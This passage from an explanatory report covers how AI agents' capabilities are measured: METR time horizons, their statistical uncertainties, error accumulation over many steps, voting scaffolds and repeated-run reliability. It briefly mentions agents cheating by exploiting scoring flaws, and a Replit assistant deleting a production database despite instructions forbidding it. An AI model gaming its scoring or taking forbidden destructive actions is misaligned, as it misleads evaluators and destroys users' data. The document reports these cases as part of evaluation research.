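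Zhang and colleagues accept either a fixed scaffold or a grid in which at least two models each run in at least two scaffolds. In both cases, they want organisers to publish a "Harness Card" that lists the tools, context rules, retries, checks, limits and points at which a person can step in. Readers can use this information to see when two scores aren't comparable, but disclosure alone doesn't make them comparable. A grid requires more runs, though Starace points out that even a second scaffold on the same benchmark would show whether a score is fragile.

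Reports of these experiments need to include software versions and technical faults. Dan and colleagues had to repair some test environments before Pi or OpenCode would install. Even then, 13 runs failed because the scaffolds and the grading software used different copies of Node, a program for running JavaScript. Those failures lower the agent's final score but have nothing to do with how well the model or the scaffold plans.

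Benchmark organisers also need repeated runs in each scaffold. Lewis ran GPT-5.5 on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks in two simple scaffolds, and the outcomes were the same for 87.6% of the tasks. Without a second run in each scaffold, we can't tell how many of the differences came from changing the scaffold and how many would have appeared between two runs in the same scaffold.

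## How long a task agents can complete, and how fast that is growing

Experiments that swap scaffolds mostly report the percentage of tasks an agent solves, which doesn't show how large the tasks were. A time horizon expresses the result in human working hours, so researchers can also use it to track models over many years. METR introduced the measure in March 2025, when the best agents could complete tasks that take people about an hour. In November 2026, METR reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models.

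### Timing people, then running agents

METR first finds out how long each task takes a person. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the agents, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks*, a blogger's account of the original paper, adds that METR paid extra for speed or success. An attempt failed if the person gave up, submitted a wrong answer or ran out of time after eight hours.

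METR sets a task's length to the geometric mean of the times people took to complete it, leaving out failed attempts, so a task that takes one person two hours and another eight counts as four hours long. If nobody succeeded, or nobody tried, a researcher estimates the time. The people timed are new to the project, so METR compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new hire or a freelancer. Someone who already knew the code would probably finish sooner.

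A long task also has to be a single piece of work. METR would count a thousand separate one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Debugging a complex system is a more typical multi-hour task, because each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

Next, METR tries each new model on a small set of practice tasks and chooses a scaffold for it, such as ReAct, Triframe, Claude Code or Codex. It then runs the agent on the main set, usually six to eight times per task, with a limit on tokens and time. Reviewers look for runs in which the agent cheated, for example by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, and correct the results.

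Finally, METR fits a curve to each model's successes and failures. An analysis that METR published in March 2026 gives the formula as

*p* = *σ*(*β*(log *h* − log *t*)), where *σ*(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*x*</sup>).

This is the curve that *Think Fast* fitted to answers without chain of thought, written with logarithms. As there, *p* is the chance of success, *t* the human time and *h* the 50% horizon, while *β* takes the place of the steepness *s*. METR estimates *h* and *β* separately for each model. For a success rate of 80%, e<sup>−*x*</sup> has to equal 1/4, which gives

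80% horizon = *h* × (1/4)<sup>1/*β*</sup>.

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. With a slope of 0.6, the curve roughly reproduces METR's results for the model and predicts the following.

| Human time for the task | log *h* − log *t* | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 4.97 | 95% |
| 1 hour | 2.48 | 82% |
| 3 hours | 1.39 | 70% |
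| 12 hours | 0 | 50% |
| 24 hours | −0.69 | 40% |
| 48 hours | −1.39 | 30% |

The 80% horizon is 12 × (1/4)<sup>1/0.6</sup>, or about 1.2 hours. An agent with a 12-hour horizon therefore fails almost one in five tasks that take a person an hour. But its success rate drops by only ten points when the task gets twice as long, so it can still complete some tasks longer than its horizon.

A model's success rate can vary widely among tasks near its 50% horizon. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, around GPT-5's horizon at the time, the model always solved about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

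### From two seconds to twelve hours

METR estimates the doubling time by plotting leading models' horizons on a logarithmic scale against their release dates and fitting a straight line. In the first version, which covered models from 2019 to early 2025, horizons rose from two seconds for GPT-2 to about 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. That is ten or eleven doublings in six years, or about one every seven months. METR also tried linear and hyperbolic growth, but both fitted much worse.

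In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* enlarged the task set from 170 to 228. METR added harder tasks and removed or repaired others that had confusing instructions, faulty scoring or easy ways to cheat. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31.

| Tasks | Models released | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original set | 2019–2025 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
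| Original set | Since 2023 | 165 days | 4.6 times |
| Original set | Since 2024 | 109 days | 10 times |
| Time Horizon 1.1 | Since 2023 | 131 days | 7 times |
| Time Horizon 1.1 | Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |

The trend became steeper because growth was faster in later years on both sets of tasks, and because the new set widened the gap between the estimates for old and new models. Although the models hadn't changed, the estimate for the first GPT-4 fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, and the estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214. METR attributes these changes mainly to the new tasks and to chance variation between runs, and thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

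The blog post *METR Time Horizons* summarized the new figures as tenfold growth a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. It predicted a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of computing budgets and companies could no longer expand it so quickly.

By then METR was running out of tasks that the best models failed. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Of the 19 software engineering tasks estimated to take more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least once and four reliably. The tests without chain of thought later ran short of tasks that GPT-6 Astra failed.

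When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. A month later, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before the model's release and could not establish any upper limit. The model solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's tests. METR judged the model roughly on trend, partly because of information from Anthropic, but could no longer check this with its own tasks.

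### The update of November 2026

METR responded by building harder tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports time horizons of up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. That is again close to tenfold growth a year, so the predicted slowdown had not appeared. However, a trend line averages over many months, so it would be slow to show a recent change.

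Some of the new tasks would take people far longer than any in the old set, and others are more open-ended. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models now usually match or beat the skilled people it tested. A task such as making a program run faster has no single right answer, so researchers can score people and models and compare the results directly, which is different from measuring a time horizon. Human time is also a less useful measure here, because METR can't easily time people on work that they do worse than the model.

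The new figure is lower than the old trend implied. If horizons had started from Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February and doubled every 3.6 months, public models would have passed 27 hours in June. The new tasks may be harder than old tasks that take humans the same time. The 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 was also probably too high, for reasons METR gave in March. Either way, it would be a mistake to join the two sets of measurements into one line and read the gap as a slowdown.

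Forecasts of the horizon show how hard its level is to determine. In January 2026, Cotra, who now works at METR, gave a median guess of 24 hours for the end of the year. After the result for Opus 4.6, Cotra called this guess much too conservative and expected over 100 hours on similar tasks, if anyone could still measure it. The published figure was much closer to the January guess, but it comes from different tasks and covers only public models, so it doesn't settle which forecast was better.

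### Tasks without a quick check

All of these horizons come from tasks that a program can score. METR also tested models' judgement on two tasks where nothing in the environment reveals whether an answer is good. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems and METR's researchers graded the designs. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments.

Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, reports that models did worse than people at scoring the arguments. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Yet METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These verdicts are hard to reconcile unless a design can pass METR's bar without being worth using.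 It is clearer that models improved over the year than how well they can now design evaluations.

METR had noticed similar weaknesses in June. In an open-ended research task, Mythos 5 chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. It also sometimes misread subtle instructions in difficult software tasks. METR thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research and development in frontier projects lasting several weeks.

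One explanation is that training by reinforcement learning needs a reward, which developers can supply automatically in coding and mathematics but not for the choice of a research direction. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, the research group Epoch AI found faster growth on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, and cautioned that other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

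An agent loop is also less helpful for such tasks. In the auth.ts repair, the model could run the tests to confirm that its edit had worked. A model that designs an evaluation can run the code, but a successful run doesn't show that the evaluation measures anything interesting. Adding a separate critic wouldn't solve this if the critic were another language model with equally poor judgement.

Newsroom America quotes Sayash Kapoor and Matt Putz on the update. Kapoor, one of the researchers behind the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, welcomed the more creative tasks and was not surprised that models fell short on them. Putz, who worked on the update at METR, expects trends on this kind of work to remain hard to establish.

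### The choice of tasks

The graph covers software tasks, but according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, researchers and businesspeople share it as a sign that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers.

METR rejects that reading. Its tasks are self-contained and have clear goals, while most jobs involve other people and results that no program can score. In earlier work, METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their results dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. In other fields, it found similar exponential growth but very different horizons, and expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that internal figures from OpenAI and Google show far shorter horizons for real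 work than METR's trend suggests.

Even among software tasks, a few can substantially change a model's measured time horizon. About 15% of the tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 are public, so a model might have seen them in training. When METR left these out, most models' 50% horizons changed by no more than 5% to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell from 12 hours to just over seven. Almost all of the drop came from RE-Bench, a group of five machine-learning tasks in which the agent optimises something. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and Opus 4.6 is unusually good at optimisation in general. METR concluded that the high scores were probably legitimate and that the drop showed how much the estimate depends on a handful of tasks.

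METR regards the choice of tasks as the largest source of uncertainty. Its confidence intervals reflect this because they come from resampling its task families, the tasks within them and the individual runs. For many models, the interval extends by a factor of about two in each direction. But the intervals don't account for how results might differ on messier work outside the set, because resampling uses only the tasks METR already has.

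### Uncertain human times

The horizontal scale of the graph is uncertain too. METR had timed people successfully completing only five of the 31 longest tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 and relied on estimates for the others. Its March analysis found that 80% of individual human completion times fall within a factor of three of a task's "true" length, and 80% of researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four.

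Errors in METR's estimates of task length don't cancel out at the top of the range. METR is more likely to have overestimated the length of the tasks with the longest recorded times, just as the highest scores in a noisy exam tend to include some luck. A model that solves these tasks therefore appears to have a longer horizon than it has.

METR tried to estimate how much noise in the human times affected the horizons by adding more noise, measuring how the horizons changed, and extrapolating back to zero noise. This suggested that the horizon of Opus 4.6 should be 25% to 40% lower. The extrapolation is very uncertain, because adding noise sometimes made no difference to the horizon and sometimes more than doubled it. As a simpler check, METR treated every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task, which reduced the horizons of recent models by only 10% to 15%.

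Accounting for failed human attempts has the opposite effect. If two people solve a task in three hours and four others give up, a typical skilled person probably needs more than three hours, but METR averages only the two successful times. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, finds that including failures raises horizons by 28% to 47%. The two corrections come from separate analyses and may not combine neatly, but they are similar in size and could largely cancel out.

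ErnestScribbler also carried the uncertainty in human times through to the final results, which widened the confidence intervals for horizons by 14%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would put the November horizon anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. Doubling times, however, changed by less than 10% in every variation.

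This difference arises because an error that made all of METR's human times too long by the same factor *k* would also make every model's horizon too long by *k*. On a logarithmic scale, this moves each point by log *k* but leaves the slope, which is the growth rate, unchanged. At the current rate, an error of 2.3 times would therefore shift the date at which models reached a given horizon by a little over four months.

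The doubling time would change if the error in METR's task lengths grew or shrank as tasks got longer. ErnestScribbler raises the possibility that METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, but did not have the data to test it. Those people would finish the hard tasks faster than the people who did the easy tasks would have, so METR would understate the length of hard tasks relative to easy ones. In that case, horizons would be growing faster than the published trend.

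The time a task takes a human may also be a poor guide to how hard it is for an AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take humans 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. Outside that range, difficulty rose roughly as METR assumes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

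This weakens comparisons of growth rates between periods. In METR's newer estimates, GPT-4 had a time horizon of 3.5 minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached an hour. About three of the four doublings between them were below 30 minutes, where doublings are easier, and trends that start in 2023 include them. But the criticism can't explain the growth since early 2025, which was all above 30 minutes. Fithian recommends reading time horizons together with plots that show how well human time predicts difficulty, and Kinniment and colleagues include an appendix of diagnostics in their update.

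### Easy failures and the shape of the curve

Fitting a logistic curve can distort the estimated horizons. The curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but models sometimes fail tasks that should be trivial. If the curve predicts 99.9% success and the model achieves 90%, the fitting method applies a large penalty, which a shallower curve reduces. Making the whole curve shallower lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% horizon. No task in the old set is longer than 30 hours, so there is little data to keep the curve from overestimating success on long tasks.

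This means better results can shorten a model's measured time horizon. METR recalculated Opus 4.6's horizons as if it had solved every task under 15 minutes, which is strictly better than what it really did. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.

The analysis followed a mistake in METR's software, which until March 2026 had included a penalty on steep slopes that also made the curves too shallow. Removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. METR then tried other reasonable ways of doing the calculation.

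| Calculation for Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon, in hours |
|---|---|
| Standard method | 12.0 |
| The same slope for every model | about 8.4 |
| Correcting for noise in human times | 7.6 |
| Private tasks only | 7.2 |
| Private tasks only, corrected for noise | 5.3 |

The version with one slope for all models best predicted results on task families that METR had left out of the fit. All of the alternatives in the table lower the headline figure, the last one to less than half. They stay within the published interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, though the lowest is right at its edge. METR's reply to critics of the curve is partly a concession, because the single estimate for a top model depends heavily on how the curve is fitted. But the published interval was wide enough to cover the reasonable alternatives.

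Opus 4.6 is the most extreme case because it was nearest the end of the old set. The choice of curve matters less for models in the middle of the range.

### What longer horizons reveal about scaffolds

Every point on the graph represents a model in a scaffold that METR chose for it, so part of the growth could come from better scaffolds. For example, a planner program that divided large tasks into small ones would raise the line, just as a better model would. A longer horizon alone therefore doesn't show that agents depend less on outside control.

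METR's change of software in January gives some idea of how large the effect might be. It moved from Vivaria, which it had built, to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. On the same tasks, GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0 and o3's from 94 minutes to 78, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher in Vivaria, which METR took as reasonable evidence that both were somewhat sensitive to their scaffold and prompts. On the enlarged set of tasks, the three models METR compared had nearly the same horizons in both systems.

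The largest of these differences, GPT-4o's, would amount to about two months of progress at the current rate. Scaffold effects of this size can change the order of two neighbouring models on the graph, but they are far too small to explain the trend, since horizons grew about two-hundredfold from GPT-4 to Opus 4.6. The test is weaker evidence about control logic, because METR was replacing the software that runs its tests and did not set out to compare a minimal loop with an elaborate one.

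The horizons that models reach in simple scaffolds are stronger evidence. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of roughly five hours, and METR's separate comparison found that it did about as well in a plain ReAct loop as in Claude Code. ReAct has no fixed plan or critic, so the model must have decided the order of several hours of work by itself. But the comparison only covers horizons well below 27 hours, and a plain loop might do worse than Claude Code on longer tasks if it handled a full context window badly.

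The oldest points on the graph are harder to interpret. METR did not rerun GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 for Time Horizon 1.1, partly because this would have required significant changes to the scaffold that handles tool calls. Any trend that goes back to 2019 therefore compares models tested in quite different setups.

Recent progress may also depend on whether models have tools. On WeirdML V2, a machine-learning benchmark that gives models no external tools, Epoch AI did not find the acceleration it saw elsewhere, though it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, too little to rule one out. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not focused their recent reinforcement learning on working without tools. If that is right, some of the growth in time horizons reflects training in how to use a loop. Such training would make models better at planning inside a minimal loop but would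 not remove their need for one.

The scaffold could become more important as tasks grow from hours to weeks. Cotra points out that several people can't usefully share the work of debugging one failing test, because each step depends on everything before it. A month-long software project is much easier to divide, and may consist of many shorter tasks. Agents that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might make progress on projects of any size, with some agents managing and others carrying out the pieces. On such projects, a time horizon would partly measure how well a model or a fixed program had organised the work.

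Cotra doubts that this will work completely, because people on a large project rely on a shared understanding of the whole project that written task lists don't capture. Dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs this understanding might take two months, so an agent doing the dividing would also need a very long time horizon.

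## Reliability over many steps and repeated runs

A project that lasts for weeks contains thousands of actions, and an agent can finish it only by getting nearly all of them right or repairing its mistakes. A time horizon summarises how often an agent succeeds but doesn't show why it fails. A scaffold that checks and retries can rescue many runs that fail because of random slips, but retrying won't help much if the agent can't do something the task requires.

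### How small errors add up

Suppose that an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, that its errors are independent, and that one error ruins the run. The chance of *n* correct steps in a row is then *p*<sup>*n*</sup>. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, solve this for the number of steps at which the success rate falls to *s*:

*n* = ln *s* / ln *p*.

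| Reliability per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 | less than 1 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

Raising an agent's accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% would look like a tiny improvement on a benchmark of single steps, but it lets the agent complete ten times as many steps before making an error. Sinha and colleagues argue that benchmarks of short tasks can therefore make progress seem to slow while the length of task a model can complete is still growing quickly.

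The assumption that one error ruins the run is too harsh for most agent work. In the auth.ts repair, a wrong edit would have led to another failing test, and the model could have tried again. Suppose that the agent notices a share *d* of its errors, undoes them and repeats the step as often as necessary, without false alarms. Each attempt is right with probability *p* and wrong but unnoticed with probability (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*). The agent repeats all other attempts, so the step ends correctly with probability

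*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)).

For *p* = 99% and *d* = 90%, this comes to about 99.9%, and the number of steps at which half of all runs have failed rises from 69 to 687. The agent has to repeat fewer than one step in a hundred. A check that catches nine errors in ten therefore improves reliability about as much as using a model that makes a tenth as many errors. The calculation is the same whether the model or the scaffold initiates the check.

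The calculation only works for errors the agent can undo. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) mentions an assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it. The check also has to catch the errors the model tends to make. A test suite may catch them, but a model reviewing its own work may repeat the misunderstanding that caused the error.

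METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), reports, based on a sample of failed runs, that models had become much better at adapting to mistakes instead of repeating actions that didn't work.

### Ord's half-life model

METR measures tasks in human working time, not in steps. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applies the same reasoning to time by assuming that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that a person would need for the task. If *T*<sub>50</sub> is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length *t* is

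*S*(*t*) = 2<sup>−*t*/*T*<sub>50</sub></sup>.

The horizon then works like a half-life. An agent with an eight-hour horizon has a 50% chance of completing one eight-hour day of work, but only a 25% chance of completing a two-day task, because it has to succeed on both days.

Ord expects a constant rate because long tasks may consist of many subtasks, all of which have to succeed. The subtasks needn't be equally long. The model predicts the same result for an hour-long task whether one divides it into six ten-minute pieces or into one 20-minute piece and 40 one-minute pieces.

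It also gives the horizon at any other success rate. The 80% horizon should be 0.32 times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about one-seventieth of it. A 50% horizon of 27 hours, the highest METR reported for public models in November 2026, would imply horizons of about 8.7 hours at 80%, 4.1 hours at 90% and 23 minutes at 99%.

When Ord proposed the model, it fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own curve did, and it uses one number for each agent instead of two. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had horizons of 59 minutes at a 50% success rate and 15 minutes at 80%. The model predicts a ratio of 3.1 between the two horizons, and Ord considered the measured ratio of about four to be within the margin of error.

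People did better on long tasks than a constant failure rate would imply. They succeeded on about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half, which implies a success rate of about 6% on 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded on more than 20% of those. Ord suggests that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes. The sample also mixed strong and weak performers, which would produce a similar pattern.

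### The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons

Claude Opus 4.6 doesn't fit the half-life model, which predicts that the 50% time horizon will be about 3.1 times the 80% horizon. In February 2026, METR estimated Opus 4.6's horizons at 14.5 hours for 50% and about one hour for 80%, a ratio of about 14. After METR corrected the mistake in its software in March, the estimates were 12 hours and about 1 hour 10 minutes, a ratio of about 10. Under the half-life model, a 50% horizon of 12 hours would imply an 80% horizon of nearly four hours.

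The ratio was already too high for earlier models. In METR's original paper, 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

Part of the gap for Opus 4.6 comes from METR's shallow fitted curve, and METR's other calculations narrow it considerably. The ratio is about five with the same slope for every model and about six after a correction for noise in the human times. It would have been between four and five if Opus 4.6 had solved every task under 15 minutes. All of these are above 3.1, so a single half-life seems wrong for this model, but the error is probably smaller than it appears from the headline figures.

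Ord gave up the constant rate in February 2026, after seeing a new analysis of METR's data. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, adopts a curve with a second parameter, *k*:

*S*(*t*) = 2<sup>−(*t*/*T*<sub>50</sub>)<sup>*k*</sup></sup>.

This is the Weibull distribution, which engineers use to describe how machine parts wear out. With *k* = 1 it is the half-life model. The failure rate falls as the task goes on if *k* is below 1, and rises if *k* is above 1. The estimates of *k* were below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. These estimates changed little as models improved, so longer horizons came from a lower overall failure rate.

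Estimated horizons at high success rates depend heavily on the choice of curve. With *k* = 0.6, a 27-hour horizon implies about four hours at 80% but less than a minute and a half at 99%. The half-life model gives 23 minutes at 99%. The Weibull curve and METR's own curve fit the data about equally well, but Ord notes that the Weibull's 99% horizon can be one-twentieth as long as METR's. Ord therefore calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain".

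METR doesn't report time horizons at 99% reliability. To estimate them, it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could easily distort the result. An agent would have to succeed about 300 times in a row to show, with 95% confidence, that it fails less than 1% of the time. Companies that need 99% reliability on a particular kind of work would have to measure it themselves.

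### Failures that depend on the task

The half-life model also treats tasks of the same length as equally hard, which METR's repeated runs contradict. GPT-5, for instance, always solved about a third of the tasks near its horizon and never solved another third. If every attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, six attempts at the same task would all end the same way only about 3% of the time. A 50% horizon therefore mostly reflects how many tasks of a given length the agent can do, and much less the role of chance in any one task.

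The pattern holds across the rest of METR's data. Nguyen and Fithian's reanalysis found that the agent either always succeeded or always failed in 83% of the sets of repeated runs. If success depended only on the agent and the task's length, this would have happened in about 60% of sets. The expected figure is that high because many tasks are much too easy or too hard for a given model.

Differences between tasks can also explain the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of all tasks and 30 hours on the other half. Its failure rate is constant within each task, but the combined results give a 50% horizon of 3.6 hours and an 80% horizon of 42 minutes, a ratio of about five. Most successes on long tasks come from the easier kind, so the failure rate appears to fall as tasks get longer.

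Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to the original paper. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a mixture of tasks with constant but unequal failure rates could produce any curve of METR's type whose 50% horizon is at least four times its 80% horizon. Tasks in which the failure rate rises could also produce such a curve. The ratio of ten for Opus 4.6 therefore rules out a single half-life for all tasks, but it doesn't show that errors within a run are dependent or that agents become more reliable as they go on.

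Repeated runs show that both chance and the task itself affect whether an agent succeeds. Merlet Echavarría, whose analysis Zhao cites, estimated the task length at which models succeed in four out of four runs half the time. It was 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon. If runs were independent with a single half-life, it would be four times shorter, and if the task alone determined the outcome, the two horizons would be the same. The estimate falls between these two cases.

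This limits what control logic can add. A scaffold that checks the answer and retries after a failure could bring success close to certainty on the one-third of tasks where GPT-5 had mixed results. On the tasks GPT-5 never solved, retrying would only add cost, unless the scaffold also supplied knowledge or tools the model lacked.

### Models that have the plan and still fail

To test whether models fail at long tasks because they plan poorly, Sinha and colleagues removed the need to plan. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with integers from −99 to 99. On each turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The words supplied the plan and the dictionary supplied the knowledge, so the model only had to carry out the steps.

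Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time. But when answering without reasoning, even Qwen3-32B, the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models, made an error within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, it would have taken 69 turns for half of the runs to contain an error. Larger models completed more turns before making an error, although the task requires almost no knowledge and no planning.

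The models also became less accurate from turn to turn. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so the decline doesn't come from carrying an old mistake forward. They suspected that the decline came from either the growing length of the conversation or the errors in it, and they separated the two effects by rewriting the model's earlier answers.

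With a completely correct history, models of more than 200 billion parameters were still almost perfect at turn 100. Models did worse as the researchers inserted more wrong answers into the history. This is likely because language models learn to continue text in the style it began in, so a history full of mistakes makes further mistakes more likely. Larger models still had this problem, and asking models to check themselves only partly fixed it.

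Qwen3 models with thinking turned on were unaffected even when every earlier answer was wrong, and their reasoning didn't refer back to those answers. Removing old turns from the context also helped models that weren't using thinking. In 2025, then, either a trained model or its scaffold could solve this problem, much as with the other behaviors that scaffolds first supplied and models later learned in training.

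Thinking also let models execute far more steps in a single answer. Even very large models couldn't reliably add more than about six numbers at once without it. With thinking, GPT-5 reached 2,176 steps at 80% accuracy, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If errors are independent, GPT-5's result corresponds to one mistake in nearly 10,000 steps. This is consistent with GPT-5's valid plan of 1,729 actions in the Miconic domain.

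Adding numbers is much simpler than an agent's usual work, but the experiment is still important for interpreting failures on long tasks, because a model that goes wrong at step 500 may have had a good plan.

### Steps that get harder in longer tasks

Zhao's 2026 experiments show that thinking doesn't remove every effect of task length. At each step of a task, Qwen3-8B multiplied the previous result by one listed number and added another. Each 24-step task was the first half of a 48-step task, so Zhao could compare the same steps at both lengths. With thinking on, the model attempted 100 tasks of each length, eight times each.

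In the first experiment, it got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when 24 more steps followed. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b showed the same pattern, getting the first 48 steps right about 32 percentage points less often when the task had 96 steps.

For both models, the longer lists of numbers in the prompt accounted for the largest part of the effect. For Qwen3-8B, doubling the task added only 144 tokens to the prompt, far too few to strain a context window. When Zhao gave the model the true result of step 24 and presented the second half as a new task, its error rate fell back to about that of a short task.

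A scaffold could use this by splitting a long task into parts and restarting the model at each checkpoint with only what the next part needs. But Zhao's restarts depended on a correct intermediate result, which an agent doesn't normally have unless something has checked its work. Both models are also small and the tasks involve no tools, so the size of the effect in current agents is unknown.

The finding makes METR's data harder to interpret. Zhao used METR's repeated runs to estimate how the failure rate changes within a task and found no sign that it falls. For all five leading models in METR's older data set, the estimates suggested that it rises. However, these estimates rely on the assumption that the opening steps of a long task are no harder than those of a short one, which was false in the experiments. An agent might fail on long tasks because mistakes build up or because the whole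 task is harder from the start, and records of only the final outcome usually can't show which. Zhao recommends that benchmarks also record whether each run is still correct at fixed checkpoints.

### A million moves without an error

A scaffold can improve reliability much further by dividing a task into single steps and checking each one. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) did this in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* for Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model that doesn't reason at length before answering.

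Each call to the model produced one move. The prompt contained the general strategy, the current position and the previous move, and the model returned the next move and the resulting position. The scaffold discarded any answer that was longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, since such answers were more often wrong. It kept sampling until one valid answer had appeared three more times than any other.

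If the right answer has probability *p* and competes with a single wrong one, a lead of *k* votes selects the right answer with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)<sup>*k*</sup>).

At 99.9% reliability per step, a run of this length without voting would contain about a thousand errors. Requiring a two-vote lead at each step would give the run a 35% chance of having no errors, and requiring a three-vote lead would raise that to 99.9%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so very long tasks don't need many more votes per step.

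The system made all the moves correctly. Most steps needed only the first few votes, though one took 18 rounds. Voting works only if the calls don't all make the same mistake. In a trial of 10,000 steps, two separate runs never failed on the same step. In the full run, the same error did recur on some steps, but discarding suspicious answers made this less common.

GPT-4.1-mini did very little of the planning. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy and defined the steps, and the scaffold passed the position from call to call and selected the answers. They designed it this way to separate carrying out instructions from working out what to do, and they describe automatically finding a good way to divide a task as an open problem. The result is strong evidence that outside control can make a modest model extremely reliable, but only on a task that someone has already reduced to small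 steps whose answers can be compared.

By the same formula, voting can't make up for a lack of ability. If a wrong answer has a 60% chance and the right one 40%, voting until one answer leads by ten votes selects the right answer less than 2% of the time. On the tasks GPT-5 never solved, voting would have made its failures more consistent.

Dividing a task so finely also prevents the model from detecting earlier mistakes, because each call includes only the current position. *LEAD* (2026), a study of step-by-step division on Tower of Hanoi and the checkers puzzle, treats the inability to recover from errors as the main bottleneck. Sinha and colleagues found that old turns can mislead a model, but those turns also contain the information it needs to detect a mistake.

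### Succeeding every time

Someone who gives an agent the same kind of task every day cares whether it works each time. Researchers measure this with pass^*k*, the chance that an agent succeeds on all of *k* attempts at a task. The better-known pass@*k* is the chance that it succeeds at least once in *k* attempts.

Two agents with the same average success rate can have very different pass^k and pass@k scores. Suppose one agent always solves the same three-quarters of its tasks and never solves the rest, while another has a 75% chance of solving each task on every attempt. With four attempts, the first agent scores 75% on both pass^4 and pass@4, while the second scores only 32% on pass^4 but 99.6% on pass@4. A scaffold that can reliably check answers could make the second agent nearly perfect by retrying failed tasks, but retrying wouldn't help the first. Without such a check, the first agent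 is more useful because its owner can learn which tasks to give it.

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University tested this kind of reliability in 15 models, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They used GAIA and 26 customer-service tasks from the τ-bench benchmark, and the agents attempted each task five times. The researchers also reworded instructions, made tools fail and asked the agents how confident they were in their results.

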